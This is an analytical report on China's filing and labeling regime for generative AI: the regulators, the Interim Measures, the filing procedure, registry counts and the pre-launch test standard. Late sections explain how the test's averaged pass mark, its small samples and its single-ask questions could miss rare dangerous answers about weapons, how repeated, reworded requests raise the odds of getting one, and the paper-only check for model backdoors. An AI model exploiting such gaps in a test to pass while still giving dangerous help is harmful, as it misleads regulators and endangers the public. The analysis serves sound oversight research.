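# China's filing and labeling rules for generative AI as safety regulation

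## What the rules are and who issues them

China regulates generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, mainly through two duties on the companies that offer it. Since 15 August 2023, companies offering the public a service that can sway opinion have had to assess the service and file it with the internet regulator. Since 1 September 2025, companies have also had to label what their AI generates. China has no general AI law, and the law firm guide *Artificial Intelligence in China*, by DLA Piper, lists narrower rules for particular technologies. Regulators write a short rule for each new technology when it starts to cause problems, basing it on older laws about networks and data. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls this the "small-incision" approach.

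### The regulator and its partners

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) leads on most of these rules. It began in 2011 as the State Internet Information Office, a unit of the government's information office, which was the state name for the Communist Party's external propaganda office. In 2014 it merged with the staff office of a party group on cybersecurity that Xi Jinping chaired. Since a reorganization in 2018 it has sat directly under the party's Central Committee as "a single institution with two nameplates", one for the party and one for the state. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) traces this history and adds that the CAC's director at the time was also a deputy head of the party's propaganda department. The agency's powers have grown well beyond propaganda. Laws of 2016 and 2021 gave it the coordinating role in cybersecurity, data security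 and personal information. In 2022 it fined the ride-hailing company DiDi US$1.2 billion for breaking those laws, but withheld the full decision on national security grounds.

The CAC issued all four main AI rules jointly with other regulators, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security each time. Six other central regulators joined it for the 2023 rules on generative AI, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). Their priorities differ. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is responsible for promoting the AI industry, while the Ministry of Public Security runs the police and is concerned about fraud and deepfakes.

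| Rule | In force | Signatories besides the CAC |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation-algorithm provisions | 1 March 2022 | Industry, public security, market regulation |
| Deep synthesis provisions | 10 January 2023 | Industry, public security |
| Interim Measures | 15 August 2023 | Development and reform, education, science and technology, industry, public security, broadcasting |
| Labeling measures | 1 September 2025 | Industry, public security, broadcasting |

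Much of the practical detail is in technical standards issued by National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260). The committee formally belongs to the national standards administration, but it has close ties to the CAC. SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, published the agenda of TC260's March 2026 plenary, which lists Wang Jingtao as both chairman of TC260 and a deputy director of the CAC.

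### What binds and what does not

Only the National People's Congress and its standing committee pass laws in the strict sense. The relevant ones are the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. They contain little about AI, although the Cybersecurity Law has included a general clause on it since January 2026. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, which rank below laws. Ministries issue rules for their own fields, called departmental rules, which rank below administrative regulations. All four rules in the table are departmental rules, whether they are titled "provisions" or "measures", and they bind companies across the country.

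Departmental rules come from State Council agencies, and DigiChina's study casts doubt on whether the CAC is one, so the legal rank of its rules is uncertain. This matters more to scholars than to companies, because ministries that clearly belong to the State Council signed each of the four rules. China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet-based Information Service* (2022) lists the deep synthesis provisions as a departmental rule without qualification.

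Standards are either mandatory or recommended. A mandatory national standard has a number beginning "GB", and nobody may sell or provide a product or service that fails it, according to the summary in China Justice Observer's *Standardization Law* (2017). The state only encourages companies to adopt a recommended standard, which is marked "GB/T". TC260 also issues its own technical documents. *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024) describes these as "quasi-standards" that fill the gap until a national standard is issued.

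The labeling standard, GB 45438-2025, is mandatory, while GB/T 45654-2025, which sets out how to make and test a generative AI service, is only recommended. This probably leaves only a small gap, because GB/T 45654 was written to support filing and, as Legal 500 notes, regulators widely use recommended standards to judge compliance. Ignoring the standard is not in itself illegal, but a company must still get its service past officials who use it.

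### Four rules in three and a half years

Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* traces the 2022 recommendation-algorithm provisions to public anger at shopping platforms that charged customers different prices and at algorithms that put pressure on delivery workers. The provisions created the algorithm filing, an online form in which a company gives its name, the type of algorithm, where it uses the algorithm and a self-assessment. Their definition of a recommendation algorithm includes "generative or synthetic–type" algorithms (Toner, Creemers and Webster, *Translation*, 2022), so the filing system already covered systems that generate text and images some months before ChatGPT came out.

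"Deep synthesis" is the official Chinese term for making or altering text, images, sound or video with deep learning and similar techniques. The provisions on it date from 25 November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, but their drafters had deepfakes and fraud in mind. The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), available in English in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, already contained much of the later system. Providers must conspicuously label synthetic content that could mislead people and must verify their users' real identities. Firms that supply the technology to other firms must also file. App stores must check each service's assessment and filing.

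The CAC and its partners then issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023, after a stricter draft in April. The translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) has 24 short articles, three of which matter most.

Under Article 2, the Interim Measures cover the use of generative AI to provide services to the public in mainland China, including services that reach users through a programming interface. They do not cover companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public. A laboratory can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally without being subject to the Interim Measures.

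Article 4 requires providers and users to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", the party's official list of civic virtues, and to keep out material that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent, obscene, or false and harmful. It also requires providers to prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and privacy, and make their output more accurate. It does not mention weapons, hacking or autonomous behavior by AI, though the ban on content "endangering national security" is broad enough that an official could apply it to some of these. Article 9 strengthens the content rules by holding the provider responsible as the producer of whatever the model generates.

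Article 17 requires a provider whose service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm under the 2022 provisions. The CAC has used this requirement to build a second, much heavier procedure, the generative AI filing, in which officials test the model before they list it, although the article's text appears to add nothing new. The written penalties are modest. Where no other law supplies a penalty, regulators can warn, criticize publicly and order corrections, and can suspend a service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

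The labeling measures and their mandatory standard followed in March 2025 and took effect that September, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). They call for an explicit label that people can see or hear and an implicit label in the file's metadata. Under Article 12, in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), a company that files an algorithm or undergoes an assessment under the earlier rules must also submit its labeling materials. Regulators have since added other rules, including measures on humanlike companion chatbots that took effect in July 2026.

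### The public-opinion trigger

Whether a company has to file depends on the phrase in Article 17 about public opinion and social mobilization. None of the AI rules defines it, but a CAC regulation from 2018, four years before ChatGPT, does. That regulation lists forums, blogs, chat rooms, public accounts, short videos, live streams and similar services. It then adds any other online service that gives people a channel for voicing opinions or that could "incite the public" to take part in particular activities (Creemers's English version, *Translation*, 2018). Lawyers at Latham & Watkins concluded in *China's New AI Regulations* (2023) that this could capture almost every internet service.

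Under the 2018 regulation, companies assessed themselves and submitted a report, which local internet officials and police then reviewed on paper. The checklist covered moderation staff, real-name verification, user logs, help for police investigations, and measures against illegal information and "the risk of losing control over social mobilization", meaning the government's loss of control over crowds. The China Media Project, a research group that studies the Chinese press, interpreted the regulation at the time as an effort to make the internet politically safe for the Communist Party, with internet users as the danger.

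For generative AI, officials seem to use a simpler working test: whether the product is offered to the public. Drawing on interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024, the pseudonymous Bit Wise found in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, that the heavier filing generally applied to all ordinary chatbots and image generators, and perhaps to some products for business customers. Under either reading, the requirement depends on a service's reach, so it covers a weak model behind a popular app but not a far stronger one that a company keeps for its own engineers.

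### One word for safety and security

English-language discussion of these rules often goes wrong over the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security". *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), an English translation of GB/T 45654 from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that "safety" suits the prevention of accidents and unforeseen problems, and "security" the prevention of deliberate abuse or sabotage. The standard's drafters used "basic security requirements" in their English title, while CSET uses "basic safety requirements". AGORA's texts also vary, with "security assessments" in the Interim Measures and "safety assessments" in the labeling measures.

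A Chinese document about AI *anquan* may concern hackers, faulty software or forbidden speech. Regulators have a separate term, "content security", for keeping illegal or politically unacceptable material out of what a service shows. Much of what appears as "AI safety" in translation is content security.

Frontier risk is different from content security. The term covers severe harm from the most capable models, and it usually refers to three dangers. A model might coach an untrained person through making a deadly virus. An AI agent might break into a power company's network on its own. Or people might lose control of a system that keeps pursuing a task after its operators have tried to shut it down. A chatbot that declines to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests has passed a test of content security, but that test doesn't show whether it would help someone make the virus.

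### Registration or license

The 2022 provisions contain both registration and licensing rules. To register, a company must file its algorithm within 10 working days after launching the service. The authority checks that the filing is complete and, if nothing is missing, must accept it within 30 working days and add the service to a list. A company that wants to carry news also needs a license, and may not start until the authority has judged and approved its application.

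As written, Article 17 requires registration, but Bit Wise quotes two scholars who reached opposite conclusions about how officials apply it. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many AI firms now only had to register their assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan found that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with the model, which made the procedure work more like licensing.

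Calling the requirement a filing rather than a license has legal consequences. The central government can create a license only by law, administrative regulation or State Council decision (Ross 2004, *Rethinking Government Approvals*). The Interim Measures are a departmental rule, so they cannot create one. Under the *Administrative Licensing Law of the People's Republic of China* (text from CECC), license applicants can also ask for a review or sue, and the state may not alter a valid license at will. If the filing is a license in practice, the CAC can refuse applications, and companies lack at least some of the protections that should come with a license.

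Observers disagree about whether filing and labeling work as safety regulation, by making severe harm from AI less likely, or serve some other purpose. Some see them as political control, meant to keep forbidden speech out of AI models as the CAC already keeps it out of websites. Others see a light registration system that serves industry, with enough paperwork to reassure officials and little that would constrain companies. Still others point out that officials test models before launch, and think the state could use this review capacity to address frontier risk if it chose to.

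## How a generative AI service gets filed

Suppose a start-up in Guangzhou, the capital of Guangdong province, has downloaded an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its trained parameters), trained it further on its own data and built a chatbot app around it. To offer the app to the public in mainland China, the start-up has to complete both the CAC's algorithm filing and its more demanding generative AI filing. Chinese lawyers call this a "dual registration system", and one of them told Bit Wise that companies were bound to find it confusing.

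Bit Wise's ChinaTalk study is still the fullest account of how the two procedures fit together. It draws on official documents, Chinese legal commentary and interviews conducted from April to June 2024 with several Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process. The lawyers, whose number the study doesn't give, saw the process from the applicant's side and contradicted each other on some points. Bit Wise also warned that experiences might differ between companies or change within three months. Later local and central government documents confirm most of the study and resolve some of the contradictions.

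### The algorithm filing comes first

The start-up first enters its company details on a CAC website and, once they are approved, enters the algorithm's details. 广州市工业和信息化局's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, an undated guide from Guangzhou's industry and information technology bureau, lists four documents to upload: a signed undertaking, a statement of how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm security, a self-assessment, and a text for publication. The published text describes in general terms how the algorithm works, where the company uses it, and for what purpose. The company then receives a number, which it must show prominently in its app.

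Bit Wise's sources agreed that this filing was fairly easy and largely a formality. Companies file most generative models under the deep synthesis provisions, and a company that both serves users and supplies the technology to other firms may file the same model twice. Baidu, for example, has one filing for its ERNIE model's consumer app and website and another for its products for business clients.

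Many products are finished at this point, but a public chatbot must also go through a second procedure, which developed in a rather improvised way. One lawyer told Bit Wise, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." The April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures referred to the 2018 security assessment, so some lawyers at first called the new procedure "security assessment 2.0". By 2024 the CAC was running it alone, without the police.

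Lawyers disagreed in 2024 about whether companies applied for the generative AI filing or waited for the CAC to ask for it. Companies now apply in at least Guangzhou and Beijing. Under the Guangzhou guide, companies report to the provincial internet office and collect a form. Beijing has a telephone line for enquiries and applications, listed in 千龙网's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), a local news site's copy of the city's latest filing notice.

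A company that doesn't complete the required paperwork can have its app removed from app stores. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store operator announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services. The operator said the apps lacked the permits that deep synthesis services need in China, as quoted in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023), an analysis for the law firm Han Kun.

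### The papers

Bit Wise listed five attachments to the generative AI filing:

- a security self-assessment report
- the model's service agreement
- the data annotation rules
- a list of blocked keywords
- a set of test questions

The Guangzhou guide requires the same five, along with the filing form and a privacy policy. The start-up must also describe the app's functions, how its algorithm works, its training data and its content moderation arrangements.

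Three of the attachments mostly concern content security and follow the technical standard that is now GB/T 45654. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, by Bit Wise, explained them based on the May 2024 draft. The annotation rules are instructions for the staff who label training examples, and they must separate labeling that makes the model more capable from labeling that makes it safer in the standard's sense. The keyword list helps the company screen training data, user inputs and model outputs. The test questions include some that the model should answer acceptably and others that it should refuse, and the company must update them monthly.

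A company can run the standard's tests itself or hire an outside agency, but industry insiders said in 2024 that essentially nobody had hired one. The filing therefore contains the company's own findings about its product, and the company could leave things out. L-Squared, an anonymous tech worker in Beijing cited by Bit Wise, argued that firms could train on forbidden data and conceal it. Several lawyers thought the rules on tracing the source of training data would be hard to enforce. CSET has similar doubts about the stricter parts of the final standard, given how fast Chinese companies release new models.

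Provincial officials may make up for some of this by asking for more than the standard requires. The draft required a bank of 2,000 test questions, but the technology company NetEase advised developers to prepare between 5,000 and 10,000 because provincial offices are often stricter. NetEase sells compliance services, so it has some interest in making the process sound demanding, but its advice fits the lawyers' reports of officials who kept sending models back.

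### Test accounts, retraining and the decision

The start-up must also give officials access to the model before launch, so they do not have to rely on the papers. Under the Guangzhou guide, the company provides details of the programming interface and two kinds of test account, one with its additional moderation switched on and one without it. Bit Wise's description omits this detail. Many chatbots have a separate filter that catches a bad question before it reaches the model or a bad answer before it reaches the user. With the filter off, an examiner can see what the model itself writes.

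The application then moves through two levels of government:

1. The provincial internet office reviews the papers and tests the model.
2. If it is dissatisfied, it tells the company what to fix. The company corrects its papers or adjusts the model, then submits again.
3. If it is satisfied, it passes the application to the CAC in Beijing.
4. The CAC reviews the papers again and carries out a technical review of its own.
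5. If the service passes, the company receives a filing number. If not, the company has to start the filing again.

Adjusting the model usually means fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the behavior officials want. Bit Wise's sources described several rounds of this before the authorities were satisfied. The sources disagreed about whether provincial offices tested models or only forwarded documents. Guangdong's provincial office tests them, according to the city's guide, but practice may differ elsewhere, as Bit Wise suspected at the time.

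Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced the testing to third-party agencies, but nobody could identify the agencies. The CAC had published nothing about what the examiners ask, although everyone Bit Wise spoke to expected content security to come first.

*China's AI Landscape*, Qian's ChinaTalk analysis of more than 6,000 registry records up to November 2025, puts the usual wait at two to five months, with wide variation from case to case. A start-up that waits five months can end up launching a model that competitors have already overtaken, which gives officials a good deal of leverage even if they never formally refuse anyone.

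One lawyer told Bit Wise that it wasn't really possible to fail, because a company that did not pass could change its model and try again. Even a rejection in Beijing only sends the company back to the beginning of the process. But a company could keep trying for a long time, and its chatbot would stay off the market in the meantime.

### The public list and the notice in the app

Once the start-up has its filing number, the provincial office announces the filing. The CAC later adds it to a national list, which it first published in April 2024. Each entry shows the service's name, company, province, date and filing number. It gives no test results, so readers can't tell what the examiners asked the service or how narrowly it passed.

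The start-up must also tell its users which model its product uses. 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the CAC's notice of 20 November 2026, requires every generative AI product already online to show the model's name and number in a prominent place or on the product's detail page. Beijing's notice also includes a reminder to label the generated content itself.

### Products that call a filed model

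Suppose a travel agency adds a trip-planning assistant to its app that sends each question to the start-up's chatbot and displays the reply. The agency hasn't trained a model, and officials have already tested the one behind the assistant, so the agency only has to register the assistant with the local internet office. It receives an "online number" instead of a filing number.

A registration requires less than a filing. According to the Guangzhou guide, the agency can leave out the security assessment report but must still submit a keyword list, test questions and both kinds of test account. Under the guide, filings and registrations go through the same steps up to the CAC in Beijing, whereas the CAC's notice assigns registrations to local offices. The notice is probably the better guide to current practice, since the CAC is in charge. Qian found that the review of such products usually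 takes two to three months.

The line between "using" a model and "developing" one is less clear. In Qian's dataset, a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model counts as a developer, while one that installs the same model unaltered on its own servers counts as a deployer. On that reading, our start-up needed the full filing because it trained the model further. Registration is also useful to foreign firms. In *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*, a commercial guide for companies entering the market, Sabio advises that a foreign product that directly uses a filed Chinese model will probably need only a registration.

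Registration may also be partly a response to the CAC's workload. In 2024 one lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the number of applications and was considering sorting them by risk, so that only the riskier models would face the full procedure. That August the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the filing and reduce its cost to companies. Registrations have since multiplied, but eligibility depends on whether somebody has already filed the underlying model rather than on the service's risk, so a trip planner and a chemistry tutor that call the same model take the same route.

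### When the model changes

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires companies to make filings and to update or cancel them. The draft standard called for a new security assessment after "important model updates and upgrades", but did not make clear which updates count as important.

Few updates appear in the public records. Qian found that the registry lists model families rather than individual versions, so DeepSeek's V3 and its later reasoning model R1 share one entry. Only a few developers filed again for updates in 2022 and 2023. The CAC's notice for September and October 2026 lists 133 new filings and only one change to an existing filing, though about 1,100 services were already registered.

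A service that has already been filed may need another step when it expands to new devices. Apple completed a filing in July 2026 for Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, on phones in China. In November it completed another step to add tablets and laptops, as 凤凰网科技's *Apple智能新增平板和笔记本场景备案，国行覆盖范围扩大* (2026) reported from an announcement by Shanghai's internet regulator.

Bit Wise's sources described continuing contact between the CAC and companies after launch, much like the CAC's dealings with social media platforms. Officials could use that contact to review new versions without publishing anything, but it is unknown whether they do so regularly. This matters for safety because a new version under an old name may be far more capable than the model officials originally tested.

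### How many services, and whose

The CAC's counts have grown quickly. The earliest figure below is from a CAC report cited in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025), and the August 2024 figure is from a CAC official cited by Yicai Global (2024). The year-end totals are from MLex's *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (2025) and *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The last row is from the CAC's November 2026 notice.

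| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | not given |
| August 2024 | about 190 | not given |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The authorities completed about 20 filings a month in 2024, 37 a month in 2025 and 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. The published figures don't show whether this is because there are more examiners or because each review is quicker. Registrations are growing even faster, with 224 in September and October 2026 compared with 133 filings. One of those filings was for a humanlike companion service, a category with its own new rules.

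Some sources give much larger figures, which consist mostly of algorithm filings. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* compiled the CAC's public records and found 3,739 generative tools as of April 2025. Of these, 3,234 were deep synthesis algorithms, which had gone through the easy procedure, and 505 came from the newer lists of generative AI services. Even 505 is more than the 346 filed services that the CAC reported as of 31 March, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). The most likely explanation is that Trivium's figure includes registered applications.

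Most tools in the records come from private companies. Trivium linked about 22 percent of the tools to the state, under a broad definition that included state-owned companies, public laboratories, state media and firms in which a state fund held a minority stake. Thirteen foreign multinationals accounted for 0.5 percent, mostly with features that support their existing business, such as IKEA's shopping assistant. Nearly 80 percent of the tools came from Beijing, Shanghai and the provinces of Guangdong, Zhejiang and Jiangsu.

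The number of entries is a poor measure of a company's technical strength. Alibaba and its affiliates had 66, because they run many apps, while DeepSeek had three. There were 971 tools with "large model" in their names, but Trivium's author suspected that most were lightly altered copies of a few well-known models. The author also warned of some duplicates and errors in the ownership data, which came from bulk searches of state databases with only a sample checked by hand. The broad proportions are probably sound, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

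Local governments also have reasons to increase the number of filings. Qian found dozens of cities offering one-time rewards of 500,000 to 5 million yuan (roughly $70,000 to $700,000) for each filing. Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. A company may therefore file a model it has little need to file, and a city can then cite its filing total as evidence of innovation.

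None of these datasets includes unsuccessful applications, because the CAC publishes only completed filings. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr estimated that the country had 305 models and that about 45 percent of them had completed a filing. Officials had not necessarily rejected the rest. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305, and some of those institutions may never have intended to offer a model to the public. Without a count of applications, withdrawals and repeated attempts, nobody outside the government can determine how often the review stops a model, or why.

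## What the tests before launch measure

Before filing, a company tests its model against a technical standard, which officials can also consult when judging it. TC260 issued the first finalized version, TC260-003, as a technical document in February 2024. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 followed on 25 April 2025 and took effect that November. TC260's public draft of October 2023, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), already contained nearly all the numbers in both versions.

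Some of the companies that have to pass these tests helped write them. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and the start-up MiniMax are among the drafters of both versions, and DeepSeek joined for the second. Other drafters include universities, state laboratories and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based organization Concordia AI, describes GB/T 45654 as a de facto requirement, although it is formally only recommended.

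### The 31 risks

The standard is based on a list of 31 risks in five groups, which closely follow Article 4 of the Interim Measures. The table below lists the groups and the minimum number of keywords and test questions for each risk, from TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). GB/T 45654 has the same figures.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk |
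|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content that violates core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false and harmful information | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age or health | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets, unfair competition | none | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, damage to reputation, breach of privacy | none | 20 |
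| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or useless answers in medicine, finance or critical infrastructure | none | 20 |

In an overview of the standards, CSET (2025) pointed out that some of these risks, such as bias, copyright infringement and leaks of personal data, are familiar to regulators everywhere, while others are specific to China's censored internet. The last group of risks in the standard has the mildest requirements. The October 2023 draft required generated content to contain no errors, which no language model could have met, but TC260-003 only requires technical measures to reduce them.

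Like Article 4, the list doesn't mention weapons, malicious software, deception by an AI system or loss of human control. A company could put questions about nerve agents under a broader heading, such as the promotion of terrorism or harm to another person's health. The terrorism heading fits poorly, because laboratory instructions alone don't promote terrorism. A company could also meet every quota without writing any questions about nerve agents.

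### Checks on the training data

Before collecting any data, the company checks a random sample from each source it is considering, such as a website, a data supplier or an open dataset. If more than 5 percent of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, which mainly means content with any of the 29 risks in the first four groups, the company may not collect from that source. After collecting, it checks a sample from each source again and may not train on any source that exceeds the same limit.

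The company then filters all the remaining data using keywords, human spot checks and classifiers, which are models that sort text or images into categories. To measure how well the filtering worked, staff examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and 96 percent must be acceptable. Software also scans at least a tenth of the data, and 98 percent of that must be acceptable. The final text, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), applies both checks separately to text, images, audio and video, so a company can't offset a bad set of images with a large amount of clean text.

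These limits still allow a good deal of forbidden material. Training sets for large models contain billions of items, and 4 percent of a billion is 40 million. The filters also do not target dangerous knowledge. A virology paper or a manual on software vulnerabilities would normally pass, because it is neither illegal nor unhealthy as the standard defines those terms.

Companies may use foreign data if they combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard gives no ratio. TC260-003 also barred them from training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws. GB/T 45654 has no such clause, although its filtering rules would exclude much of the same material.

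The standard also requires at least one reviewer to approve every annotated example meant to make the model safer, while examples meant to make it more capable need only spot checks in each batch. TC260-003 required annotation rules for all 31 risks, but GB/T 45654 only recommends them. According to AI Safety in China, the final version of a companion standard on annotation requires companies to fine-tune on at least 200 examples per risk, but cuts the minimum share of safety examples from 30 percent in the draft to 3 percent.

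### Keywords and test questions

The keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries, and the company should update it every week. The quotas in the table account for only 2,500 of these entries, all in the first two groups, and the company can distribute the rest as it likes. Under TC260-003, companies screening user input were to take measures such as suspending service when a user entered forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day. Under the 2025 text, the company sets those numbers itself and must publish its rule.

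The main test uses a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. The quotas add up to 1,130 questions, of which 850 concern socialist values or discrimination. Under GB/T 45654, the bank must also cover every language the service supports and every type of content it produces.

To run the test, the company draws at least 1,000 questions at random and puts them to the model. People judge the answers, and at least 90 percent must be free of all 31 risks. The company then draws at least 1,000 questions again and has software judge the answers, with the same pass mark. TC260-003 required two software rounds, one using keywords and one using classifiers. GB/T 45654 merges them into one. The pass mark applies to the model's own output, before any separate filter is applied. This may be why Guangzhou's guide requires a test account with the extra moderation switched off.

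The company writes both the questions and the procedure for deciding which answers are acceptable. The standard doesn't set how hard the questions must be, so a 95 percent score on one company's bank may mean less than 91 percent on another's. GB/T 45654 also suggests that companies build a bank of questions known to provoke bad answers, train the model on it and test again. This is sensible engineering, but the text doesn't require companies to keep training questions out of the final test, and reusing them inflates the model's score. The main safeguard against this is the officials' own testing.

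### Questions to refuse and questions to answer

A refusal contains none of the 31 risks, so a model that refused every question would score 100 percent on the main test. Two more question banks, each with at least 500 entries, address this problem.

One bank holds questions that the model should refuse, with at least 20 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups. The company draws at least 300 of these questions, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them, or 285 if the company draws 300. The bank has no minimum number of questions for the other 14 risks, which include harm to someone's health.

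The other bank holds questions that the model should answer. It must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health, again with at least 20 questions each. The model may refuse at most 5 percent of a sample of 300 questions, or 15. A chatbot that refuses whenever Chinese politics comes up would therefore fail, so its developer has to train it to give acceptable answers on the subject. A specialized model, such as a medical chatbot, can skip the questions on a topic like history, but its developer should then add that topic to those the model refuses.

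| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, judged by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, judged by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers, judged by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Answers, judged by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | at least 95% refused |
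| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | at most 5% refused |

### How firm the numbers are

The Chinese original of TC260-003, TC260's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024), uses *ying* ("shall") for the pass marks and *yi* ("should") for the sizes of the keyword list and question banks. A company could miss a "should" and still report that it met all the requirements, but if it missed a "shall", it had to explain why, and its overall result became "partially meets the requirements". Three people had to sign the report: the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of its legal side. The document set no penalty for a partial result, so the officials who read the report decided what to do about it.

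GB/T 45654 moved the test sizes and most of the pass marks into an appendix marked "for reference". The 90 percent pass mark for answers, which a May 2024 draft had also put in the appendix, is a "shall" requirement in the main text of the final version. The 5 percent limit on bad data sources is also in the main text. The list of 31 risks is now for reference too, but this changes little because the 90 percent rule is defined by that list.

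In most of the other checks, the assessor reviews paperwork. For example, GB/T 45654 requires companies to look regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. This is one of the few requirements in the standard about hidden behavior in a model, and TC260-003 had no equivalent. To verify it, the assessor looks for a technical plan and a record that the company has searched for backdoors, but doesn't have to search for them independently.

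The rules on updates became weaker early on. The October 2023 draft required companies to reassess a model after an important update and file again with the authorities. TC260-003 kept the reassessment, which the company organizes itself, but dropped the new filing. This probably helps explain why Qian found so few new versions in the registry.

### What an average pass rate misses

The 90 percent test works well for common and fairly mild faults. Suppose a chatbot makes a prejudiced remark in one answer out of ten. A random sample of 1,000 answers will estimate that rate to within about two percentage points, and a developer who halves the rate removes roughly half the harm. One more prejudiced remark among thousands makes little difference, so the average is a reasonable measure.

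A single useful answer about weapons, given to the wrong person, could matter more than all the other failures combined. Suppose that a model gives dangerous help with a weapon once in every 500 relevant requests, that each request is an independent trial, and, very generously to the test, that all 1,000 questions are about weapons. The expected number of dangerous answers is 1,000 ÷ 500 = 2, and the chance that there are none is (499/500)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.135. In about 13.5 percent of such tests, then, the assessors would see no dangerous answers. In the rest, they would typically see one to four, and the model would still pass, because the 90 percent pass mark allows 100 failures.

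A real test would contain far fewer relevant questions. If a company writes 20 questions about weapons in a bank of 2,000 and draws 1,000, about 10 of the 20 will come up. The chance of seeing no dangerous answer is then 0.998¹⁰, or about 98 percent. A clean result on 10 questions is weak evidence, because even a model that gave dangerous help a quarter of the time would pass all 10 about once in 18 tries.

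Raising the number of weapons questions to about 1,500 would give a 95 percent chance of catching at least one failure in a model that fails on 1 in 500. But the pass mark would still give every failure the same weight, so an insult to people from Henan province would count as much as a working recipe for a nerve agent.

The standard also has no separate pass mark for each risk, so a model could pass while failing every question on one risk, even a political one. If a bank of 2,000 questions includes the minimum of 50 on separatism, about 25 of these would appear in a sample of 1,000. A model that gave a forbidden answer to all 25 and acceptable answers to the rest would score 97.5 percent. It could also pass the refusal test, which allows 15 failures to refuse in a sample of 300. If 20 of the 500 questions in that test's bank were on separatism, only about 12 would appear in the sample.

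In practice, an examiner in Guangdong would almost certainly notice a chatbot that argued for Taiwan's independence and send it back, whatever its average score. Examiners therefore keep separatism out of filed models mainly by watching for it, and the pass mark adds fairly little. They could also reject a model over one bad answer about weapons, but outsiders can't tell whether they do, because the CAC doesn't publish its questions.

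The sampling arithmetic also assumes that each user asks a question only once, but someone who wants help with a weapon can keep asking. If the model gives a dangerous answer 1 time in 500 and each attempt is independent, a person who tries 500 times has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one. Rewording the request after each refusal will probably raise that chance. A fixed list of questions, each asked once, doesn't measure how a model responds to repeated and reworded requests.

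### How a test of dangerous capability differs

A test of dangerous capability measures how much a model could help someone cause a specific severe harm. For biological weapons, testers might identify the steps where untrained people usually get stuck, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed, and write harmless tasks that resemble those steps. They try to get the model's best performance, which can mean giving it tools, letting it try many times, or using a version trained not to refuse. They then compare the results with those of experts, or of novices who have only a search engine. For cyberattacks, they can have the model try to break into a practice network.

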